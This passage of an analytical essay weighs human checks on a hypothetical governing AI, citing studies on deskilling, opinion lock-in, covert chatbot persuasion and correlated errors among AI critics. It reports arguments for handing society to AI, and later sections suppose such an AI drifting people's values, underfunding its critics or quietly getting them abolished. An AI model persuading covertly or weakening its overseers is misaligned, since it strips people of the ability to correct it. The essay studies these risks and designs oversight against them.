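A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

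| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unassisted performance had changed significantly after adjustment, where needed, for differences between patients. Six doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two were about the same. The estimate for experienced doctors is still compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, and some of the less experienced doctors performed few procedures in the last phase.

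Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish decline may therefore have been a temporary lapse in attention rather than a lasting loss of skill. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced, and that the doctors who were already good at it learned faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the result reassuring, but doctors may improve over three years for reasons other than AI.

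All the doctors in the Norwegian study had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, so it cannot show what happens to people who learn a skill with AI from the start and may never fully acquire it. These studies also don't test the ability to judge a policy or a moral argument. Extending their results to citizens governed by an AI is an inference, though even a partial loss of skill would matter. If each citizen's accuracy fell from 70% to 60%, it would take 12 net dissents instead of six to outweigh an authority that is right 99% of the time.

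### A loop that feeds people their own opinions

People could lose their independent values even if nobody tried to change them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which an AI learns opinions from its users, repeats them back to them, and then learns them again. *Lock-in* occurs if one set of beliefs becomes dominant and hard to dislodge.

In their mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making noisy measurements and reports an overall opinion to the AI, which combines the reports and sends the result to everyone. The AI multiplies each person's stated confidence by a trust factor λ₁, and each person multiplies the AI's confidence by λ₂. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice.

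With *n* users, each trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

*n*λ₁λ₂.

With 100 users and both trust factors at 0.05, the product is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25. Recycled confidence shrinks to a quarter of its strength each time it circulates, so new measurements outweigh it and everyone converges on the truth. If both factors are 0.2, the product is 4. Recycled confidence then quadruples each time it circulates, while new measurements add knowledge only at a steady rate, so chance errors in the early measurements determine the group's answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that when the product is above 1, the probability that anyone's estimate converges on the truth is zero.

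The threshold looks easy to cross, since with 100 users, trust factors just over 0.1 are enough. But people tend to trust each opinion less as a group grows, and they may learn to discount an AI that echoes them. The AI may also have sources of knowledge other than its users. Qiu and colleagues leave open how much these effects would counteract the loop.

They then simulated it with language models. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small model, played people with opinions on a topic taken from an internet debating forum. Another copy played an expert authority whose opinions in fact came from the simulated people's own. On all four topics, the simulated population ended up near one extreme. On the legacy of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, opinions started divided around the middle of a scale from 0 to 1 and ended close to 0.9. The simulated people were told how much to trust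 the authority and received no new evidence, so the simulation illustrates a possible mechanism but doesn't show that real people would behave this way.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the diversity of the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. If the loop exists, diversity should start falling faster when a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one. On their main measure, this happened at all three replacements in the data.

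Other results were less consistent. Over the year, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Some alternative measures showed no clear change at one of the three replacements. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures indicated a loss of diversity, but only two of these results were significant.

The method attributes a sudden bend in a trend to the new version, so another change at about the same time could produce a false result. Users may also have started giving the new version different tasks. A narrower range of concepts in people's messages does not prove that their beliefs have become more alike, let alone more mistaken. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

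### Open and covert persuasion

An AI can also argue for a view directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people who had cash incentives to persuade others on UK policies. The debaters among them included four world champions. The table shows how far each group moved people's agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

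| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. People mostly could not tell which claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. This is worrying for any design in which ordinary people judge an AI's arguments.

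Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

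In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion during ordinary chatbot use, rather than in a conversation on a topic people had agreed to discuss. They gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to a custom-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the topic fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

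Covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no version of the question, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw an argument about basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received over twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

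The gap between 1 and 21 points may overstate the lasting difference, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. Velez and colleagues also deliberately restrained the covert chatbot by changing only its instructions and not training it to persuade. A company could push harder, but it would be more likely to be caught. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so auditors could look for it by repeatedly asking the same questions.

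People would consult a governing AI openly about public decisions, and it would not need to hide its arguments, so the open conversations may be the better guide to its influence on any one issue. But both studies measured attitudes to particular policies in adults who already had opinions, and neither measured whether people came to share an AI's values. One could plausibly extrapolate from these results that a society would gradually adopt an AI's values over a generation, but the fading effects give some reason to doubt it.

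### Uses of AI that improve judgment

AI assistance can also help people find what matters. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez suggests that such systems work well because they point to a spot on an image that a doctor can easily inspect. Checking a fluent diagnosis, by contrast, can take as much reasoning as making one. If this untested explanation is right, an AI that directs people to evidence would preserve their judgment better than one that gives them a conclusion.

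Conversations with AI can also correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which these conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. But people can come to hold more accurate beliefs without becoming more independent in their judgment. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research showing that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories.

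The clearest sign that AI can improve people's independent judgment comes from board games. Hackenburg and colleagues note that human play has improved through exposure to programs stronger than any human. They tried something similar with 43 of their debaters, who spent eight hours studying how the AI would have handled their past conversations. Afterwards the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance. Game players can test what they have learned by seeing whether they win more often, but people who learned about values from a governing AI would have no comparable way to tell whether their judgment had improved or had simply moved closer to the AI's.

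## Whether these designs could expose a governing AI's value errors

Some people think society should let a good enough AI make its most important decisions, and that human checks would mostly get in its way. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, gives three reasons. Developers can build an AI to be virtuous, whereas the evolution of humans wasn't guided by morality. A superintelligent AI would also be better than people at hard decisions, and it could make them fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change.

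Bentham's Bulldog wants these AIs to revise their values through careful reflection instead of preserving today's values, because past societies made terrible moral mistakes without noticing and ours probably does too. The handoff should come only after people have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, reason well about philosophy, have stable but revisable values, and have done well at lower-stakes work such as running a company.

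On this view, a human veto over such an AI would be like letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. People would also use the veto most where they most needed the AI's advice, because the moral mistakes that survive are the ones people least want to correct. Bentham's Bulldog's example is the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never thought about. If this is right, widespread dissent on a moral question could even be a sign that the AI is correct.

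The chess comparison assumes both players want to win and the rules define winning. Carlsen's record proves his skill because every game has a result. A beginner can't judge his moves, but if she hired him to teach a child and he beat the child in ten moves, she could tell he had the wrong goal. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs surpass the best human philosophers. But philosophers disagree about many of the most important questions, so their praise might show only that an AI argues well, not that its conclusions are right.

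### Consent and taking decisions back

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects that people would live comfortably in a civilisation they no longer direct, and asks when most of humanity would have consented to that. This objection applies even to an AI that makes no mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand power to representatives, and that democratic participation may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions. Voters can, however, dismiss their representatives at the next election. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if conscious digital minds come to outnumber people, keeping power in human hands would disenfranchise far more beings than a handoff would. This argument depends on the contested premise that such minds can exist.

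Bentham's Bulldog would make an early handoff reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. People might need this process if the AI proved less reliable than it had seemed, or if the emergency that justified the handoff ended. However, a parliament can keep its legal powers while its members forget how to govern. Reviewing an AI's proposals gives them some practice in judgment, but none in devising plans and carrying them out. If the AI performs well, no failure will reveal that they have lost these skills.

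A society could maintain its skills by having people make some real decisions from start to finish. If they made 1% of decisions and got 70% of them right, while the AI got 99% of the rest right, overall accuracy would fall only from 99% to 98.7%. Their mistakes would do much more harm if they practised on the most important decisions.

AI companies argued publicly about the question in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to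 surrender their free will. Axios, which had published Mills's report, stood by it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei called handing over governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also called a gradual handover of society's future a terrible idea. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that support for a handover is still a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

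A society could get a governing AI without anyone in charge having wanted one. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball told a Harvard audience that people in the industry accept this future because it seems inevitable, not because they agree it is good. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks most AI companies know people don't want to hand control to AI, but the companies have no better plan. The only alternative he considers at least as good is not building superintelligent AI.

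The chess comparison is a good argument against a veto, but a society can follow an AI's decisions and still pay people to look for its errors, much as chess players study a champion's games after they are over. Even a supporter of the handoff therefore has reason to want checks, as long as the errors they reveal are serious enough to justify the expense and someone eventually acts on the findings.

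### An AI that slightly undervalues privacy

Suppose a governing AI makes 1,000 important decisions a year for a million people. A hundred of these concern projects that would collect more personal data, for example by linking medical and tax records. Before the AI took over, people who had thought carefully about such a project would have accepted the loss of privacy in return for $1 each. The AI values the same loss at 60 cents. The projects' benefits are spread evenly between nothing and $4 per person.

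The AI approves the 85 projects worth more than 60 cents. The ten worth between 60 cents and $1 are mistakes by the original standard. If its other decisions are all correct, it is right 99% of the time. Each mistake costs 20 cents per person on average, or $200,000 in total, so the ten cost $2 million a year. None is flagrant, but they all reduce privacy, so the losses add up instead of cancelling out.

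Now suppose that people gradually come to agree with the AI, and their own price for privacy falls by four cents a year.

| Years since the AI took over | People's price for privacy | Mistakes people would recognise | Mistakes by the original standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | $0.80 | 5 | 10 |
| 9 | $0.64 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | $0.60 | 0 | 10 |

Anyone who counted complaints would think the AI was improving. The next table gives one plausible way to set up each design for this case.

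| Design | Who notices | Who pays | Who judges | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate or red team | An official told to defend privacy | The legislature | The officials overseeing the AI | The same officials |
| Opposed advocates | An advocate who earns more if a project fails | The legislature | A court | The court |
| Error bounty | Anyone who studies the approvals | A public fund | A citizens' panel | The legislature |
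| Independent audit | An auditor who works out the AI's price for privacy | A public fund | A second auditor, then the panel | The legislature |
| Planted errors | Whoever compares reviewers' answers from year to year | The audit fund | The panel | Whoever trains the reviewers |
| Minority report | An official who still values privacy at $1 | The official's employer | The public, now or later | The legislature |
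| Forecasting market | Traders who expect more leaks than the AI does | The market's patron | Later events | The AI, by revising its forecasts |

The devil's advocate does not have to hold the old view of privacy herself. If she objects to all 85 approvals, ten of her objections (12%) will be right. A red team could break into a new database and prove that it exposes more than the AI predicted, but not that the exposure matters more than the AI thinks. An opposed advocate has a stronger reason to prepare each case well, but she loses whenever the judge has come to value privacy as the AI does.

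Bounty hunters face the same problem. Someone who suspects that the AI undervalues privacy can limit their checks to the 100 data projects. If a check costs $1,000 and finds half of the mistakes, the bounty must be $20,000 in the first year for the hunter to break even, which is a tenth of what a mistake costs the public. As the panel recognises fewer mistakes, the required bounty rises to $40,000 after five years and $200,000 after nine, and after ten years no bounty is large enough.

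An auditor can avoid this problem by measuring the AI's price without calling any decision a mistake. If she ranks the projects by their benefits, she will see that the AI starts approving them at about 60 cents. A second auditor can check that figure, and it doesn't depend on what people now think of privacy. Real projects involve many goods at once, so the estimate would be rougher. The same approvals could come from an AI that values privacy properly but underestimates how much data will leak. A forecasting market could help distinguish these explanations, because traders can bet on leaks.

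Planted cases can measure changes in the reviewers. Suppose someone slips the same invented project, worth 80 cents per person, into the reviewers' queue every year, and they reject it at first but approve it after year five. The comparison would reveal that their values had changed, even if none of them had noticed, but not whether the change was for the better.

If the AI undervalues a minority's interests rather than privacy, the people harmed have a strong reason to notice and may be slower to agree with it. Critics can also show the AI pairs of cases that differ only in which group bears the burden. If it decides them differently, it has to name a relevant difference or admit a mistake. This test would not expose an AI that undervalues privacy uniformly, because its decisions would not contradict each other.

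A randomly chosen panel of 20 judges still has a 67% chance of including nobody from a minority that makes up 2% of the population. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to slow AI development. A similar assembly could judge disputes over values, with seats reserved for groups often harmed by decisions.

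### Correcting the price

A panel in year ten that relied on its own values would see nothing wrong with 60 cents. To notice the difference, it would need a standard from before the change, such as a written record of the $1 price or the judgment of a community that had lived without the AI's advice.

If the panel rules for the old price, the legislature can tell the AI to value privacy at $1 and still let it choose the projects. This reverses ten decisions out of 1,000, and the AI keeps making all the predictions and plans that it makes better than people do. Similarly, someone could tell Carlsen to teach instead of win and still let him choose the moves.

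The correction could be a mistake. If 60 cents is the right price, going back to $1 blocks ten worthwhile projects and also costs $2 million a year. The two mistakes are equally expensive in this example, so the panel should choose whichever price is more likely to be right. A temporary pause would be better if one mistake were much harder to reverse than the other.

There may be no single right figure to restore. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that a collective will has no definite form apart from the procedure people use to find it. A poll, a deliberating assembly and an AI's summary of interviews could give three different prices, all reasonable. Revel and Pénigaud would therefore use AI summaries of what a population wants to guide collective decisions but not to bind them. A legislature could follow this advice by setting a range, perhaps 80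 cents to $1.20, and reviewing it regularly. The legislature should be especially wary if the governing AI offers to estimate the public's price itself.

The privacy example is also easier than some real cases, because people already have the concept of privacy. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines humans who serve ants and get satisfaction from killing anteaters. The humans farm anteaters to release near colonies and then kill. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they can't grasp the idea of an anteater farm. In another of Conitzer's scenarios, a human council guesses what the ants would want if they understood more, and its members disagree. A superintelligent AI could damage something people have no concept of, just as the ants have no concept of anteater farms. No human devil's advocate, auditor or citizens' panel would notice the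 damage, and only another AI might.

### Twenty checkers with one blind spot

Suppose that 20 checkers look for the AI's value error and that each has a 20% chance of finding it. If they work independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that they have a shared blind spot, in which case none of them can find it. The chance that they all miss it is then

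0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 31%.

Hiring more checkers of the same kind hardly helps, because the chance that they all miss an error can't fall below 30%. Dividing the same 20 people into groups with separate blind spots lowers that chance a great deal.

| Arrangement of the 20 checkers | Chance that all miss the error |
|---|---|
| No blind spot | 1% |
| A separate 30% chance of a blind spot for each person | 5% |
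| Four groups of five, each with its own 30% chance | 8% |
| Two groups of ten, each with its own 30% chance | 14% |
| One group with a 30% chance of a shared blind spot | 31% |

In every arrangement except the first, each checker has the same 14% chance of finding the error. The difference between 5% and 31% comes entirely from whether checkers fail together. Ten checkers in two groups of five, each group having its own blind spot, all miss the error 28% of the time, which is less often than a million checkers who share a single blind spot.

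Shared blind spots also make it less reassuring when checkers find nothing. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that the AI has a value error, and 20 checkers who never raise false alarms find none. If the checkers are independent, the chance of an error falls to about 1%. If there is a 30% chance that they share a blind spot, it falls only to about 24%.

This kind of blind spot spreads as a society gradually adopts the AI's values. Two checkers from communities that disagreed about privacy before the AI took over may agree ten years later. An institution that measured its checkers' independence only at the start would miss this change.

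### AI critics from different developers

AI critics built by different companies seem less likely to share blind spots. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could hand over power only if the leading companies' AIs all agreed on a plan, with investigators watching for collusion. This is a sensible protection against a company that has trained its AI to serve the company's interests, since rivals' AIs would have no reason to go along. It protects less well against mistakes that all the companies make.

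*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of AI models and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. In one set of tests, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated relationship, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models tended to have more correlated errors, so AI critics may not become more independent as models improve.

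In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three rival developers, to forecast the answers to 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when something unlikely happens. But the gap between models and people is large. If *n* forecasters' errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as

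*n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites a study in which a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about two independent votes' worth of information. By the same formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.44 between judges, and an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.3 independent votes.

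Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether it helps to pair models from different families, using 15 models with public weights. They had each model judge the same claims and trained simple classifiers to read a verdict from the model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing across families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted barely changed, from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

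A lower correlation can have so little effect because shared mistakes also depend on how often each model errs. If two models each accept a fraction *p* of false claims, they both accept

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both are wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. Lowering each model's error rate to 8%, with the correlation still at 0.36, has about the same effect. An institution that chose a critic only because a different company built it could lose the benefit of less correlated errors if that critic was less accurate.

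Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the test can't distinguish them from two models that are both right. Two AIs that consistently undervalue privacy would pass such a test for the same reason.

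High confidence doesn't guarantee that an answer models agree on is correct. In a small exploratory test of 46 hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models both gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. All four models tested got six of the questions wrong.

These studies measured errors on questions with known answers, so nobody knows how much AI models' value errors overlap. The overlap might be greater than in these studies, since developers train on much of the same text and hire from similar circles, or smaller if developers deliberately teach their models different principles. Even a skilful debate between two models could leave out any consideration that neither values.

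Communities with different moral traditions could train their own critics, which would make the critics more varied. A society could also keep a copy of an AI model from before the handoff and ask it each year how much privacy is worth. The copy's values would stay fixed while people's changed. But its information about the world would become outdated, and if the governing AI was built from it, both might have had the same error from the start.

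### Whether a good AI would pay for its critics

A well-meaning AI would want to find its own mistakes. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the dollar value it places on privacy is wrong, that such an error would cost $2 million a year, and that critics would find it half the time. It should then spend up to $100,000 a year on critics. If it puts the chance at 0.1%, it should spend at most $1,000. An AI that is overconfident about its values will therefore underfund the critics who could find its errors.

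The AI may also expect critics to do harm. If it is 90% sure that its price is right, it will think that a successful campaign to restore the old price would probably waste $2 million a year. It would then welcome critics, even unpaid ones, only if it expected them to persuade the public more than nine times as often when they were right as when they were wrong. If it were 99% sure, the ratio would have to be more than 99. An AI that cared about people could therefore still refuse to fund critics because it had little faith in the public's judgment.

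A governing AI might fund critics of its factual predictions, since it would accept their corrections when shown the evidence. That would leave out critics who think its goals are wrong.

In *Humble Superintelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) describes a different kind of AI, one that would seek approval before acting even when it believed it was right. He compares it to a philosophy professor who knows far more about Kant than her students but accepts that one of them may have the better reading. To stay humble, the AI could imagine an equally intelligent AI that disagreed with it. It would also consult real AIs with different designs and goals. Such an AI would have a reason to support dissent however confident it was in its own values. But developers who had made a small mistake in its values might also have made one in its humility, so it might listen only to critics who seemed reasonable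 by its own standards.

It is therefore safer for people to fund the critics before the handoff, through a rule the AI cannot change. The AI's government could still collect the money, just as Gujarat's factories pay for their audits without choosing their auditors.

Choosing critics by lottery would keep the AI from picking them directly, but it could still affect who is chosen by changing what citizens think. If 90% of citizens have come to agree with the AI, a lottery for 20 posts will select an average of two who don't, with a 12% chance of selecting none. Several separate bodies could appoint some of the critics instead, such as religious communities, professional associations, minority organisations and foreign universities. Some of their appointees would be cranks, but they would do limited damage as long as critics must demonstrate a claim to a panel before anyone acts on it.

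The privacy example gives a rough idea of the budget. Two independent teams that each spend $1,000 on every data project would cost $200,000 a year, a tenth of what the error costs. But nobody would know beforehand that privacy was the problem. If the teams had to cover 50 goods, each at stake in 100 decisions, they would cost $10 million a year, or $10 per person. That would be worthwhile if they corrected errors as costly as the privacy error in more than five of the 50 goods, or if correcting fewer errors saved money for many years.

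A $250 million endowment earning 4% a year would cover that budget without annual approval. The critics would need to own it outright and spread it across assets that the AI doesn't manage, since an AI that ran the economy could otherwise shrink it through taxes or inflation. They would also need their own computers and AI models, because an AI that supplied their tools could see what they were investigating and shape what they found.

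The critics would need legal protection as well as money. A charter could give them long, fixed terms, access to the AI's records and the right to publish. It could also require a written answer to every claim that the panel upholds, and pause similar decisions until the answer arrives. Repealing the charter could require two votes with an election between them. Disputes about the charter would have to go to judges who had not asked the AI for advice on the case. Courts and central banks have some of these protections, but nobody has tested the combination against an AI that could persuade the voters, legislators and judges on whom they depend.

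The AI could get the critics abolished without openly attacking them. In the privacy example, the panel upholds fewer of their claims every year and eventually none, which is also what would happen if the AI had stopped making mistakes. A legislature looking for savings could reasonably conclude that the critics had finished their work. The charter should therefore keep their budget from depending on how many errors they find, and require them to keep measuring how much the AI and the public each value privacy, even when the two agree.
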